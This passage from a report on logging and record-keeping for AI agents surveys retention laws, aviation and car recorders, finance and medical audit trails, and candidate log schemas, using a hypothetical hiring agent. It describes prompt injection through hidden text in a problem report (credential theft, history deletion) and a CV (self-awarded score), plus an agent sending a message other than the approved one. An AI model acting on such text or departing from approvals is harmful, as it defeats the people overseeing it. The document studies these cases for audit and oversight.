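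Some businesses must have regular cybersecurity audits. Both the business and its auditor must keep the relevant documents for at least five years (DLA Piper, 2025). The first certifications are due on 1 April 2028 for businesses that make more than $100 million, and smaller ones have until 2029 or 2030.

### Colorado's replacement statute

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed a narrower AI law to replace the state's broad 2024 act on high-risk AI, so older summaries of Colorado's rules are mostly useless. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers decisions made from that day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, might delay the new law.

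Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about a job. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The recruitment agent does both, and human approval doesn't exempt it. In this respect, the bill is closer to California's employment rules than to California's privacy rules.

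A deployer must keep "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for at least three years after the decision. The statute lists version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of material mitigation changes as examples but doesn't mention logs of individual actions, so a company might conclude that a list of software versions is enough.

That would be a mistake, because the company also has to be able to show that it carried out the law's other duties:

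- It must notify applicants that it uses the technology, which it can do with a prominent public notice.
- Within 30 days of a rejection, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in plain language.
- It must explain how to request details such as the system's name and version and the types and sources of personal data it used.
- It must let the applicant ask for the correction of inaccurate personal data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human review.

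To prove all this for the warehouse applicant, the company would need at least the date of the rejection, a copy of the explanation, the version of the agent in use that day and a list of the sources it consulted. The company probably wouldn't need all 25 log entries.

The right to correction makes the licence search more important. The statute doesn't require companies to correct opinions, predictions or scores, so the applicant can't demand that the company change the score of 41 itself. But a false "no match" is a factual error about whether the person holds a licence, so the applicant can ask the company to correct it and reconsider. If the log records only that a check took place, the applicant and the company may both miss the error.

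A review counts as human review only if the reviewer has training and authority, considers the relevant primary evidence available, and doesn't default to the system's output. A second click under another recruiter's account wouldn't show any of this. A short note that the reviewer had looked at the licence itself would be much better evidence.

Colorado requires developers, which it defines roughly as the EU defines providers, to keep their own records for three years after creating them. These include version identifiers, changelogs and the notices of material updates that they send to deployers. If the software firm replaces the agent's language model and this is likely to change the scores, it must notify the company and keep the notice. The verification firm may also be a developer, since the definition covers components designed or marketed for use in such a system. Even then, its duty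 to document its product doesn't clearly extend to the search for this applicant's name.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general considers a correction possible, but not if it violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. This period is of little use when a log is missing, because a company cannot recreate what its agent failed to record. The attorney general must also adopt rules on the disclosures and on applicants' rights by 1 January 2027, and these may clarify which records companies need to keep.

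### What NIST proposes

NIST has begun to look at agents specifically, but it doesn't regulate companies and its proposals are voluntary. In February 2026 its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence published a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The centre proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. As part of the project, it wanted to use logging to link each action to the agent that took it, and to track where the agent's prompts and other inputs came from.

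The paper is mostly a set of questions for industry. The centre asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how an organisation could link an action to a person's authorization. It did not set a log format or retention period.

These are still the right questions for the recruitment agent. Giving the agent its own identity would not show which of two recruiters' tasks led to a database search, so the log entry would also have to identify the instruction. "Intent" is harder to establish because the agent's written reasoning is not always reliable.

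### China, South Korea and Singapore

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. This requirement is binding, but it concerns network operation and security and doesn't require a record of why an agent rejected someone. China's labelling rules for AI-generated content also require a provider that supplies content without a visible label at a user's request to keep the related logs for at least six months.

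South Korea's AI Basic Act requires operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring, to keep documents on their safety and reliability measures. Its enforcement decree sets the retention period at five years. The duty is binding, although the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It does not expressly require operators to log each action the AI takes.

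Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI is the most specific about agents, but it has the weakest legal force because it is guidance. It recommends that organisations log and monitor what their agents do, with priority for high-risk actions, and sets no retention period.

| Rule | Who must keep what | Period | Force | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal hiring-records rule | Employers: application forms and other hiring records | One year after the record or the personnel action, whichever is later | Binding | Already in force |
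| US federal frontier-AI bills | No duty in force | None | Not law | None |
| California employment rules | Employers and others the rules cover: applications, selection criteria, automated-decision data | At least four years | Binding | 1 October 2025 |
| California privacy rules, requests | Businesses: people's requests and the responses | At least 24 months | Binding | Already in force |
| California privacy rules, risk assessments | Businesses: the assessments | Five years after completion or while processing continues, whichever is later | Binding | 1 January 2026 |
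| California privacy rules, cybersecurity audits | Businesses and their auditors: audit documents | At least five years | Binding | 1 January 2026; first certifications due 1 April 2028 |
| California privacy rules, right of access | Businesses: no express log duty, but they must be able to explain individual decisions | None stated | Binding | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 26-189, deployers | Records needed to demonstrate compliance | At least three years after the decision | Binding once in effect | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
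| Colorado SB 26-189, developers | Versions, changelogs and update notices | At least three years after the record's creation | Binding once in effect | 1 January 2027, unless delayed |
| NIST concept paper on agent identity | No duty; proposes linking actions to agents and authorizations | None | Voluntary | Published February 2026 |
| China, Cybersecurity Law | Network operators: network logs | At least six months | Binding | 1 June 2017 |
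| China, labelling rules | Providers: logs on content supplied without a visible label | At least six months | Binding | 1 September 2025 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Operators of high-impact AI: documents on safety and reliability measures | Five years | Binding | 22 January 2026 |
| Singapore, agentic AI framework | Organisations using agents: logs of agents' actions | None | Guidance | Published January 2026 |

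## Learning from recorders and record rules in aviation, driving, finance and medicine

Long before companies used AI agents, US regulators of aviation, driving, finance and medicine had to decide what to record, how long to keep it and who could read it. Few of their rules mention AI, but some would apply to an agent at a stockbroker or a hospital. The older rules also show which records were missing when something went wrong.

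### Aviation

An airliner carries two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements and settings, such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder stores the crew's conversation, radio calls and sounds such as stall warnings.

A regulation specifies what a flight data recorder must record. eCFR's *Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes* lists 91 parameters. Airliners built after 19 August 2002 must record the first 88, and the other three apply only to Boeing 737s. Rules that the FAA, the US aviation regulator, adopted in 1987 required only 6, 11 or 17 parameters, depending on when the aircraft was certified or built.

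The regulation also sets how accurate each parameter must be and how often the recorder must store it. The airline must keep the documentation needed to convert the stored values into real units. The list includes a signal for synchronizing the two recorders and a record of whether the autopilot was engaged. The recruitment agent's log similarly needs an explanation of what "status 3" means, a way to match the times in the company's log with those in the verification firm's, and a field showing whether the agent or the recruiter took each step.

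The recorder must hold the last 25 hours of operation. Airlines normally don't have to keep any of this data for more than 60 days, but after a serious accident that ends the flight, they must remove the recorder and keep its data for at least 60 days, or longer if the authorities ask.

#### From two hours of sound to 25

Cockpit voice recorders kept 30 minutes of sound when they came into use in 1966. The required minimum later rose to two hours. That is enough if the aircraft crashes, because the recorder loses power and stops. It is often too short if the aircraft lands safely and nobody realises at once that something serious has happened.

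In July 2017, an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended to 100 feet and passed over two aircraft on the taxiway before it climbed away. By the time the airline learned how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates accidents, still identified several safety problems, but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions or what they thought they were looking at.

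The NTSB listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten the relevant sound, and at least 14 more after that. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raised the minimum recording time to 25 hours for new aircraft. Airliners built since 16 May 2025 must comply, and smaller aircraft have until 2027 or 2029. Congress separately required 25-hour recorders on existing airliners by 16 May 2030, according to the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*.

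The FAA estimates that installing a 25-hour recorder in a new aircraft costs at most about $5,200 more than installing a two-hour one, whereas replacing the recorder in an existing aircraft costs at least about $25,000. Adding a field to an agent's log is probably also cheaper before launch than after.

The wrongful rejection of a job applicant is much more like the Air Canada approach than like a crash. The agent keeps running, and the company finds out about the mistake only if the applicant complains. A 25-hour recorder would hold about 52,000 of the recruitment agent's log entries, so it would overwrite the record of the licence search a day after the rejection.

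#### Who may listen

After an accident, the NTSB usually takes the voice recorder. The U.S. Code prohibits it from publishing any part of the recording, but requires it to publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. In a lawsuit, a party can obtain more of the transcript only if a judge has reviewed it privately and found that a fair trial requires it. A party can obtain the recording itself only if the transcript is not enough, and the court must restrict the recording's use to the case. Parties may not use any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident.

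WNYC's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* traces the ban on publishing these recordings to a particular crash. Shortly before it, the crew had joked about flight attendants' dating habits and said they wanted the joke on the recorder in case they crashed. The release of the recording embarrassed the pilots and the airline.

Pilots still worry about how others will use the recordings. Thirty-seven commenters raised privacy concerns about the 25-hour proposal. Some feared disciplinary action, and some expected crews to talk less openly, which could cause accidents. The FAA answered that it is not allowed to use the recordings to impose civil penalties or act against a pilot's licence. It conceded that it has no control over what an airline does with a recording after getting the recorder back.

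Unlike an agent, the recruiter who supervises it has a career to protect. If the company disciplines recruiters for approving rejections too quickly, some may leave each case open for a minute before approving it. The review times would then look better but be a less reliable measure of how carefully recruiters check each case. The company could avoid some of this by keeping the data it uses to investigate the agent separate from the data it uses to assess recruiters.

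The protection of cockpit recordings failed in 2026, when people reconstructed approximate cockpit audio from spectrograms that the NTSB had published. Spectrograms are pictures of the frequencies in a sound. The reconstructed audio included some from the crash of UPS flight 2976 in Louisville. According to NTSB's *Docket Status*, the agency then temporarily closed all its public investigation files. An NTSB spokesperson told KRDO that "nobody was aware that you can recreate audio from a picture". A company that releases charts or summaries of its agent's log should likewise consider what someone could reconstruct from them.

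### Driving

The event data recorder in a car is much simpler. It measures things such as speed, braking and throttle position, and it saves the last few seconds when an airbag fires or the car detects a strong enough impact. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, standardised these recorders in 2006 because crash investigators needed comparable data on what the car was doing just before impact. The rule applies only to recorders that manufacturers choose to install, but nearly all new cars have one.

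The original standard for event data recorders in cars required five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings a second. A 2022 study found that this was often too short to capture the critical manoeuvres in crashes at intersections or when a car left the road. NHTSA's December 2024 rule, *Event Data Recorders*, therefore extended the period to 20 seconds, with ten readings a second, which increases the readings of each value from ten to about 200.

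In May 2026, a second rule with the same title, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), moved the 2024 rule's start from September 2027 to 1 September 2028 and gave most manufacturers until September 2031 to bring all their new cars into line. Most guides to the 2024 rule still give the old date. Manufacturers had pointed out that the recorder holds the readings in temporary memory until a crash. If the crash cuts the car's power, the recorder needs enough reserve power to finish saving them, and 20 seconds of data takes longer to save. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay and argued that the change needs only a little more memory and minor software updates.

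An agent has a similar weakness if it holds its log entries in memory and saves them only when the task ends. If the program crashes before then, the company loses the record of the run it most needs to examine.

Saving detail only around a trigger is attractive for agents too, because it would reduce storage and the amount of personal data kept. A company could keep full payloads for a few days, and for longer when a rule blocks an action or a tool returns an error. This would catch an offline licence register but not the misspelled name, because a search that returns "no match" looks like a normal success.

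#### Who owns the data

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event data recorder belongs to the car's owner, or to the lessee if the car is leased. Others may retrieve it only in certain cases, such as when the owner consents, when a court orders it or when it is needed for an emergency medical response. Federal safety investigators and traffic researchers may also use it, provided they don't disclose who the owner is. Before this law, it was often unclear whether an insurer or a manufacturer could read the data without the owner's permission.

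An ownership rule works reasonably well for cars because the data mostly describes the owner's car and how someone drove it. It would work badly for the recruitment agent because the software firm or the hiring company could plausibly claim to own the log, while the applicant has the most to lose from what it contains. The applicant is more like a pedestrian hit by the car, and the Act gives pedestrians no right to the data. Rights of access for the people a record describes, like those in California's privacy rules, suit agents better than an ownership rule.

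NHTSA also explains that downloading the data leaves the original in the recorder unchanged. Exporting an agent's log should work the same way, so that an investigator can compare the copy with the original.

#### Recorders for automated driving

An ordinary event data recorder may not show whether a person or the software was driving. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep themselves in a motorway lane without the driver's constant attention, requires a separate recorder for this. It makes an entry whenever the system is switched on or off, the driver overrides it, the system prompts the driver to take over, or it begins an emergency manoeuvre. Each entry includes the time and, where relevant, a reason. The United States doesn't apply this regulation.

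A group from the engineering association IEEE asked NHTSA to adopt IEEE's own standard for such recorders, which it described as a "scientific witness" that separates human from machine operation. It also wanted digital keys to stop outsiders from reading or deleting the data through the car's diagnostic port. The group opposed the delay, but NHTSA went ahead with it.

The UN's short list is probably the best model for recording a person's involvement with an agent. For the warehouse rejection, it would mean logging when the agent asked the recruiter to decide, when the recruiter answered, and whether the recruiter changed anything. The log wouldn't prove that the recruiter paid attention, just as a car's log showing that the driver was nominally in control wouldn't prove that the driver was watching the road.

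### Finance

Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires US stockbrokers, which the law calls broker-dealers, to keep many of their business records, including account ledgers, order records and communications about the firm's business. They must keep ledgers and some other core records for six years. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reports that broker-dealers must keep communications for three years and investment advisers must keep them for five. The SEC and the industry's own regulator, FINRA, may inspect the broker-dealers' records.

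A regulator that investigates a broker for fraud depends heavily on records the broker keeps. In 1997, the SEC allowed brokers to store these records electronically if nobody could rewrite or erase them, a format known as WORM ("write once, read many"). WORM protects the records well, but a firm's working databases change all day, so many firms had to run a separate archive just for the regulator.

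Since 2023, under amendments the SEC adopted in 2022, firms have had the option of replacing unalterable storage with a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped history of every change and deletion. The history must include who made each change, where applicable, and must allow the firm to recreate the original record.

The audit trail described in the SEC's Rule 17a-4 tracks changes to stored records rather than an agent's actions. Suppose a broker's agent sends a client the wrong price, and an employee later corrects the price in the stored message. The audit trail would show the correction, but not where the agent got the wrong price, unless the firm had recorded that as well. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise that its storage meets the rule even if its customer can't explain what an agent did.

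When a broker stores its records with an outside company, that company generally has to promise the SEC in writing that it will provide them. In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, SIFMA, the industry's trade association, asks the SEC to drop this requirement. InvestmentNews reports SIFMA's complaint that the promise makes cloud storage difficult and that the SEC has rarely, if ever, relied on it. A hiring company that leaves its agent's log with a software firm may have no such promise from anyone.

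#### What FINRA wrote about agents

FINRA's annual report on the firms it oversees first discussed AI agents in its 2026 edition, published in December 2025. Several commentators say this edition sets expectations. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) refers to FINRA "articulating expectations" for governance, testing and monitoring. DLA Piper (2025) infers that FINRA expects some human oversight or adapted quality control, although it also quotes FINRA's phrase "may want to consider". RegTech Analyst's *GenAI governance tops FINRA’s 2026 agenda*, which relays the views of the compliance-software vendor Theta Lake, goes further and calls AI governance a matter of "live supervisory expectations requiring demonstrable controls".

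The wording of FINRA's *GenAI*, the relevant chapter of the report, doesn't support the conclusion that a broker has to keep an agent's internal traces (the full record of its model calls and intermediate steps). A broker who reads only such summaries might think it does.

| Subject | FINRA's wording | Does it create a duty? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision in general | A firm "must have a reasonably designed supervisory system" | Yes, under FINRA's existing Rule 3110 |
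| Prompts and outputs | Monitoring "may include storing prompt and output logs" | No |
| Model versions | Monitoring may include "tracking which model version was used and when" | No |
| Agents' actions | Firms "may wish to consider" questions such as "how to track agent actions and decisions" | No |
| Agents' written reasoning and intermediate steps | FINRA warns that multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace, but doesn't suggest keeping a record of it | No |

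*Emerging Trend in GenAI* (2026), by Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes the kinds of agent that the firms FINRA regulates were beginning to use. The article carries a disclaimer that it "does not create new legal or regulatory requirements" and reminds firms that the existing rules are technology-neutral and still apply.

Those existing rules are the main reason for a broker to keep agent logs. If an agent emails a client about a trade, Rule 17a-4 covers the email as a business communication, just as if an employee had written it. It is less clear whether a message from one of the firm's agents to another counts as an internal communication. A firm that lets an agent act for clients without keeping records would also struggle to convince an examiner that its supervision was reasonable. The law firms' advice is therefore sensible, even where FINRA's suggestions are not binding.

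FINRA's 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. Almazora (2026) writes in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* that the report warns of agents' "limited auditability" and suggests detailed activity logs. It also suggests giving agents narrow system access, keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, and establishing clear authority to shut them down. A quarter of FINRA's firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. These are still suggested practices, but a broker who ignores them two years in a row will find that harder to justify.

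The SEC may soon change which communications brokers must keep. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the SEC had two record-keeping proposals on its agenda for October. One would clarify or remove the test of whether a communication relates to a broker's "business as such", which caused trouble when the SEC fined firms over employees' use of private messaging apps. The SEC had apparently published neither proposal by early December. A clearer test could also help settle which messages between AI agents a broker must keep.

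### Medicine

In the US, the federal health-privacy law, HIPAA, protects patients' data at hospitals, insurers and their contractors. Part 11 of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations protects the reliability of electronic records about products such as drugs.

HIPAA's Security Rule requires organisations to have audit controls, which are mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic patient data, and to review the records regularly. Many hospital employees need access to patient files, so restricting access can't prevent all snooping. The hospital also has to be able to find out afterwards if, for example, a clerk opened a neighbour's file. The rule doesn't list the fields that a log must contain.

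A hospital reads its own logs, and federal officials can demand them in an investigation. Patients have no general right to see who opened their files. They can ask for a list of certain disclosures over the previous six years, but the list leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and the hospital's ordinary operations.

#### Does HIPAA's six-year rule cover logs?

HIPAA's Security Rule doesn't clearly require hospitals to keep audit logs for six years, though many guides tell them to. The six-year period applies to documentation, which includes an organisation's written policies and procedures and a written record of any "action, activity or assessment" that the rule requires it to document.

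The six-year retention requirement could cover logs, because the rule requires organisations to record system activity and a log is a written record of that activity. It could also exclude them, because the duty to record activity and the duty to document compliance are in separate provisions. In that case, a hospital would have to keep its logging policy and the reports of its log reviews for six years, but not every entry showing that a nurse opened a file.

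The second interpretation fits the text better, because the provision on audit controls could easily have required every log entry to be kept for six years, but it doesn't. A hospital may still have good reasons to keep logs that long, since the government has six years to start proceedings for a civil penalty. But a vendor who presents six-year log storage as an explicit HIPAA requirement is overstating the rule. The government also proposed stricter security rules in January 2025, so hospitals need to check the current text before they set a retention period.

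Access logs have a more basic weakness when the user is an agent. They show which account opened a file, so if an agent works through a nurse's account, the log will attribute the agent's actions to the nurse. HIPAA requires a unique identifier for each user, but it defines a user as a person or entity, which doesn't obviously include software. Giving the agent its own account is still the only way to make the log accurate, though the log wouldn't show why the agent opened the file. An agent summarising one patient's history may have good reason to open 40 documents in a few seconds, which would look like theft if a clerk did it.

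#### The FDA's audit trails

Part 11 dates from 1997 and covers electronic records that the FDA's other rules require, such as the production records for a batch of pills. The fear was that someone could change a failed laboratory test to a pass without leaving a trace, which is harder on paper. Part 11 therefore requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the time of every operator entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide what was there before. The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record, and the FDA may inspect and copy it.

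In 2003, the FDA announced in guidance that it would generally not enforce Part 11's specific audit-trail requirements, and it advised companies to base their decisions on the risk to product quality and safety. The underlying rules on dates, times and reliable records continued to apply. The audit-trail requirements are still in the regulation, so companies can't treat them as repealed, but vendors shouldn't imply that the FDA punishes every missing audit trail.

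Two of these ideas would help with the recruitment agent. If the verification firm discovers its mistake and changes "no match" to "match", its system should keep the first answer, because that answer led to the rejection. It also makes sense to keep the audit trail for as long as the underlying record, so that a company doesn't keep a rejection for four years and its explanation for six months. The company would still have to reconcile this with its other retention periods.

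Part 11 assumes that an "operator" makes the changes. If an agent edits a production record, it is safest to log the agent as the operator and also name the person responsible for it. If the log names only the person, a reader could assume that a human checked the value.

### A flight recorder for AI

In 2017, well before the current AI agents existed, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that robots should carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as a device that records all relevant data, including the internal state of the robot's "ethical governor", the part that evaluates possible actions against ethical rules. An investigator could then find out why the robot had made a wrong decision.

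Later work made the proposal more concrete. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) suggested recording what the robot senses, the high-level decisions it makes and the commands it sends to its motors. The recorder would stamp each record with the date and time and overwrite the oldest data when full. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) then set out a draft open standard, under which the black box could be a piece of hardware or just software.

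Without such a recorder, accident investigators have to rely on witnesses and whatever the manufacturer happened to keep. If every manufacturer used the same format, investigators could also compare accidents involving different products and find faults that no single company had noticed. Records of near misses would be useful evidence too. In some ways, a recorder is easier to build for a software agent than for a robot, since the agent's prompts and tool calls are already digital and no physical device has to be recovered after an accident. At least one logging tool, Agent Flight Recorder, is named after flight recorders.

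The comparison is weaker for internal state. An ethical governor that applies explicit rules has an internal state that an engineer can read, such as "rule 3 blocked this action". A language model's internal state is a vast set of numbers that nobody can yet reliably translate into reasons, and the model's written reasoning is not a dependable substitute. A recorder could therefore show what the recruitment agent received and did, but often not exactly why it acted that way.

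Agents also have no equivalent of the NTSB. The NTSB has the legal power to obtain the recorder and experts who can read it, and it plays no part in fining the airline. It publishes its findings so that other airlines can learn from them. An authority under the EU AI Act can demand a provider's logs, but the national enforcement system it belongs to can also impose fines, so providers have a reason to hand over only what they must. In most other cases, the company that ran the agent investigates itself, although it has the most to lose from the findings. A standard recorder would help much less if only that company could read it.

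Privacy is also harder to protect. A flight data recorder mostly stores facts about a machine, and the voice recorder captures only a few professionals, who know it is there. The recruitment agent's log records the CVs of 2,000 people a day. Most of them never agreed to help improve the agent, and some don't know it exists. Pilots mainly need protection from the record, while applicants also need access to it. Copying aviation's secrecy rules would keep applicants' data from being published, but could also prevent a rejected applicant from seeing the licence search that led to the rejection.

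The most immediate obstacle is that nobody has agreed on which parameters to record. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) noted that researchers would have to determine what to record, how often, over what period and with what privacy protection. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) similarly noted that an ethical black box is hard to design because someone must first identify the relevant ethical metrics. Every airliner has an altitude and an airspeed, but a recruitment agent and an agent that pays invoices may have hardly any measurements in common.

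The aviation list suggests a partial solution. It requires many parameters only "when an information source is installed", so an aircraft that lacks an instrument doesn't have to record that instrument's readings. The requirements in a list for agents could likewise depend on the tools each agent has. Any agent that can send email would have to record the recipient and the approval, and any agent that can search an official register would have to record the exact search and the reply. The recruitment agent and the invoice agent would then have different logs, but an investigator would know what to expect in each.

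## Deciding what each log entry contains

If the warehouse applicant complains, an investigator will want to know nine things about the rejection:

- who gave the agent the task, and what they asked for
- which agent acted, and in which version
- what the agent proposed to do
- which rule applied to the proposal, and whether the proposal passed
- who approved it
- what the software actually ran
- what changed as a result
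- which documents and other sources the agent had read
- who delegated what to whom

A company can work out most of its log's fields from these questions before it looks at any standard. In its guide to record-keeping under the EU AI Act, the Spanish regulator AESIA (2025) similarly recommends that a company first identify why it needs a record, then set the record's objectives and scope, and only then choose the fields.

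Companies easily forget to record who gave the agent its task, because every log entry already has an account name. But the account name alone doesn't identify who that was. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes a solution that identity specialists increasingly favour, in which the agent identifies itself as an agent and proves who it is acting for and what it may do. The log entry can then name both the agent and whoever it is acting for.

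The sources matter because text that an agent reads can change what it does. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who asks an agent to summarise recent problem reports about a software project. One report contains hidden instructions to read the developer's cloud credentials, send them to an outsider and delete the project's history. The agent has permission to do all of this, so the log shows only ordinary-looking tool calls. A job applicant could likewise use white text in a CV to tell the agent scoring it to award 100 points. An investigator could find that instruction only if the log identified the exact text the agent had read.

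### Three lists of fields

The list that comes closest to answering the nine questions is by Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their prototype records eight fields for each action:

1. Intent: the tool the model proposed to call, and the exact inputs.
2. Policy evaluation: the rules that applied, the version in force, and whether the result was to allow, deny or escalate.
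3. Human approval: who approved, when, and what the approval request looked like.
4. Execution: the command that actually ran, with its exact inputs.
5. Effects: the reply, the change or the error, as opposed to the agent's description of it.
6. Context provenance: the sources and earlier tool replies the agent used, and whether it was working in a test system or the live one.
7. Code provenance: hashes of the agent's software, its tools and any add-ons.
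8. Delegation provenance: which agent asked for the action, within what limits, and where to find the matching entry in that agent's log.

The list has no field for the person who set the original task. It also doesn't explicitly include the language model's version. The model usually runs on another company's servers, so it isn't part of the agent's own code. The model's written reasoning is left out on purpose.

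Separate fields make a log much easier to search. In tests on simulated workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for rule checks and delegations. Searches that used the fields returned only relevant entries, while with plain text search about 1 result in 77 was relevant for rule checks and 1 in 13 for delegations. The comparison is a little unfair to text search because the fields were designed for such questions, but that is also a good reason to decide which questions a log should answer before choosing its fields.

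The Spanish guide, which isn't binding, lists 19 attributes that AI records often contain. AESIA doesn't present them as a minimum. The list covers inputs and outputs well, with attributes for the identity, source and type of the input data, the outputs, the quality of the results, and the model's version and configuration. It has no separate attribute for a tool call, a rule check, a human approval or the limits of a delegation. The list seems designed for a system that gives a person an answer, whereas the recruitment agent also sends the email.

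The guide's example of a system that evaluates employees for promotion is closer to the recruitment agent. The suggested log for that system includes each candidate's profile, the scores and assessors' comments, the user who performed each action, and the decision with its justification. It also includes alerts about discriminatory patterns, such as repeatedly promoting people of one gender.

The third list comes from *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a common log format for agents. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF, the body behind many internet standards. It is one person's proposal, which the IETF has not adopted, and the current version expires on 19 February 2027. The format has 12 mandatory fields, including the time, the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome, links to the previous record, and whether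 the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The identity of the language model is optional.

The draft's biggest omission is raw inputs and outputs, which it bans from the records to protect privacy. The records store hashes of them instead, so the record of the licence search would contain a hash of the search request but not the name. An investigator who suspected a particular misspelling could hash a request with that spelling and check for a match, but couldn't learn the name from the hash without guessing it correctly. The draft lets a company keep the raw text in a separate system, linked by the record's number, and the company would need to do so for this search.

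The draft also has no dedicated field for an ordinary approval. It can record that the agent referred a case to a person and that a person intervened, but it has no clear way to record that the person reviewed the proposal and agreed. Its claims about laws and standards also need checking. The August 2026 version still gives that month as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the EU had postponed them in July, and it describes ISO/IEC 24970, the draft standard on logging, as a standard on life-cycle processes.

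Many companies will start with OpenTelemetry, a free and widely used standard for collecting data about running software. Its conventions for AI agents were still in development in late 2025, but they included standard names for the agent, the tool, the model requested, the model that answered, and settings such as temperature. A shared identifier could link steps in different systems if each system passed it on. Prompts, tool inputs and tool results were optional, and the conventions recommended leaving them out by default. A company that installs OpenTelemetry and changes nothing may get a log much like the ordinary application log of the licence check, which recorded that a check took place but not the name.

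| Question | Agent Flight Recorder | Spanish guide | Agent Audit Trail | OpenTelemetry, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the task? | No field | User, context and purpose | No field | User and conversation, but not their authority |
| Which agent and version? | Hashes of code and tools | Model version and configuration | Agent and version; model optional | Agent and model |
| What did it propose? | Tool and inputs | Only as part of the outputs | Tool and a hash of the inputs | Optional |
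| Which rule applied? | Rule, version and result | No field | Optional reference to a rule, without its version | No field |
| Who approved? | Person, time and what they were asked | Only in the promotion example | Referral or intervention | No field |
| What ran? | Exact command | Time of each action | Tool and a hash of the inputs | Tool; inputs optional |
| What changed? | Reply, change or error | Outputs | Outcome and a hash of the reply | Errors; reply optional |
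| Which sources? | Sources and their hashes | Identity, source and type of data | Optional hash of the input | Optional |
| Who delegated what? | Requesting agent and limits | Links to other records | Receiving agent and a hash of the task; limits optional | Links between steps, but not the limits |

None of the four covers all nine questions, so the most practical solution is probably to use OpenTelemetry for the technical fields, since many tools already support it, and add the company's own fields for the task, the rule, the approval and the delegation.

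### A complete entry for one rejection

Suppose the agent sends the warehouse applicant's rejection on 10 March 2028, as action 24 of the 25. A complete entry might look like the one below, where the codes "7c1e" and "a44d" stand for much longer hashes.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry | Application 20417, action 24 of 25 |
| Task | Recruiter R-07 on 6 March: "Screen applicants for the warehouse supervisor job" |
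| Agent | Recruitment agent, version 4.2.1, using its own account on behalf of R-07 |
| Model and settings | Recorded in action 1 of this application; no change since |
| Sources | CV as extracted, hash a44d; job requirements, version 5; licence result, action 11; score of 41, action 19 |
| Delegation | Licence check by the verification firm's agent, action 10; permission to search one register for one person; the firm's reference V-5531 |
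| Proposal | 14:31:38: send a rejection to the applicant, inviting them to submit proof of a licence within 14 days; hash of the message 7c1e |
| Rule check | 14:31:38: "A recruiter must approve every rejection", version 3; result: ask a recruiter |
| Approval | Recruiter R-12 opened the case at 14:31:41 and approved message 7c1e at 14:32:05, without changes; copy of the screen in the payload store |
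| Execution | 14:32:06: the mail service received message 7c1e, with the applicant's address |
| Effect | 14:32:08: the applicant's mail server accepted the message |
| Recorded by | The mail gateway, not the agent |

All times are in UTC. A supervisor can see from the entry alone that the recruiter had the case open for 24 seconds. The entry also shows that R-07 set the task and R-12 approved the rejection, so an investigator knows whom to ask about each.

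The entry gives the location of each payload (the CV, the email and the name that the second agent sent to the licence register) and a hash to check it against, but not the payload itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues separate records from payloads in the same way, so that someone can check the record without seeing its sensitive contents. This works only if the payloads still exist when the applicant complains. If the verification firm has deleted its payload for V-5531 by then, the reference in the entry will still be correct, but nobody will be able to use it to retrieve the payload.

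Storage is a poor reason for leaving fields out. The prototype adds 512 bytes per action, or about 26 megabytes for a day with 50,000 actions. The payloads take up far more space, but the company can store them separately.

### When the approval was for something else

The entry has separate fields for the proposal, the approval, the execution and the effect because they can differ. Suppose the mail service refuses the approved message because of a formatting error, and the agent tries again with a shorter template that leaves out the invitation to submit proof of a licence. A log with the single line "rejection sent, approved by R-12" would not show that the recruiter had approved a different, fairer message. Separate fields would reveal the change because the hash of the approved message would not match the hash of the sent one.

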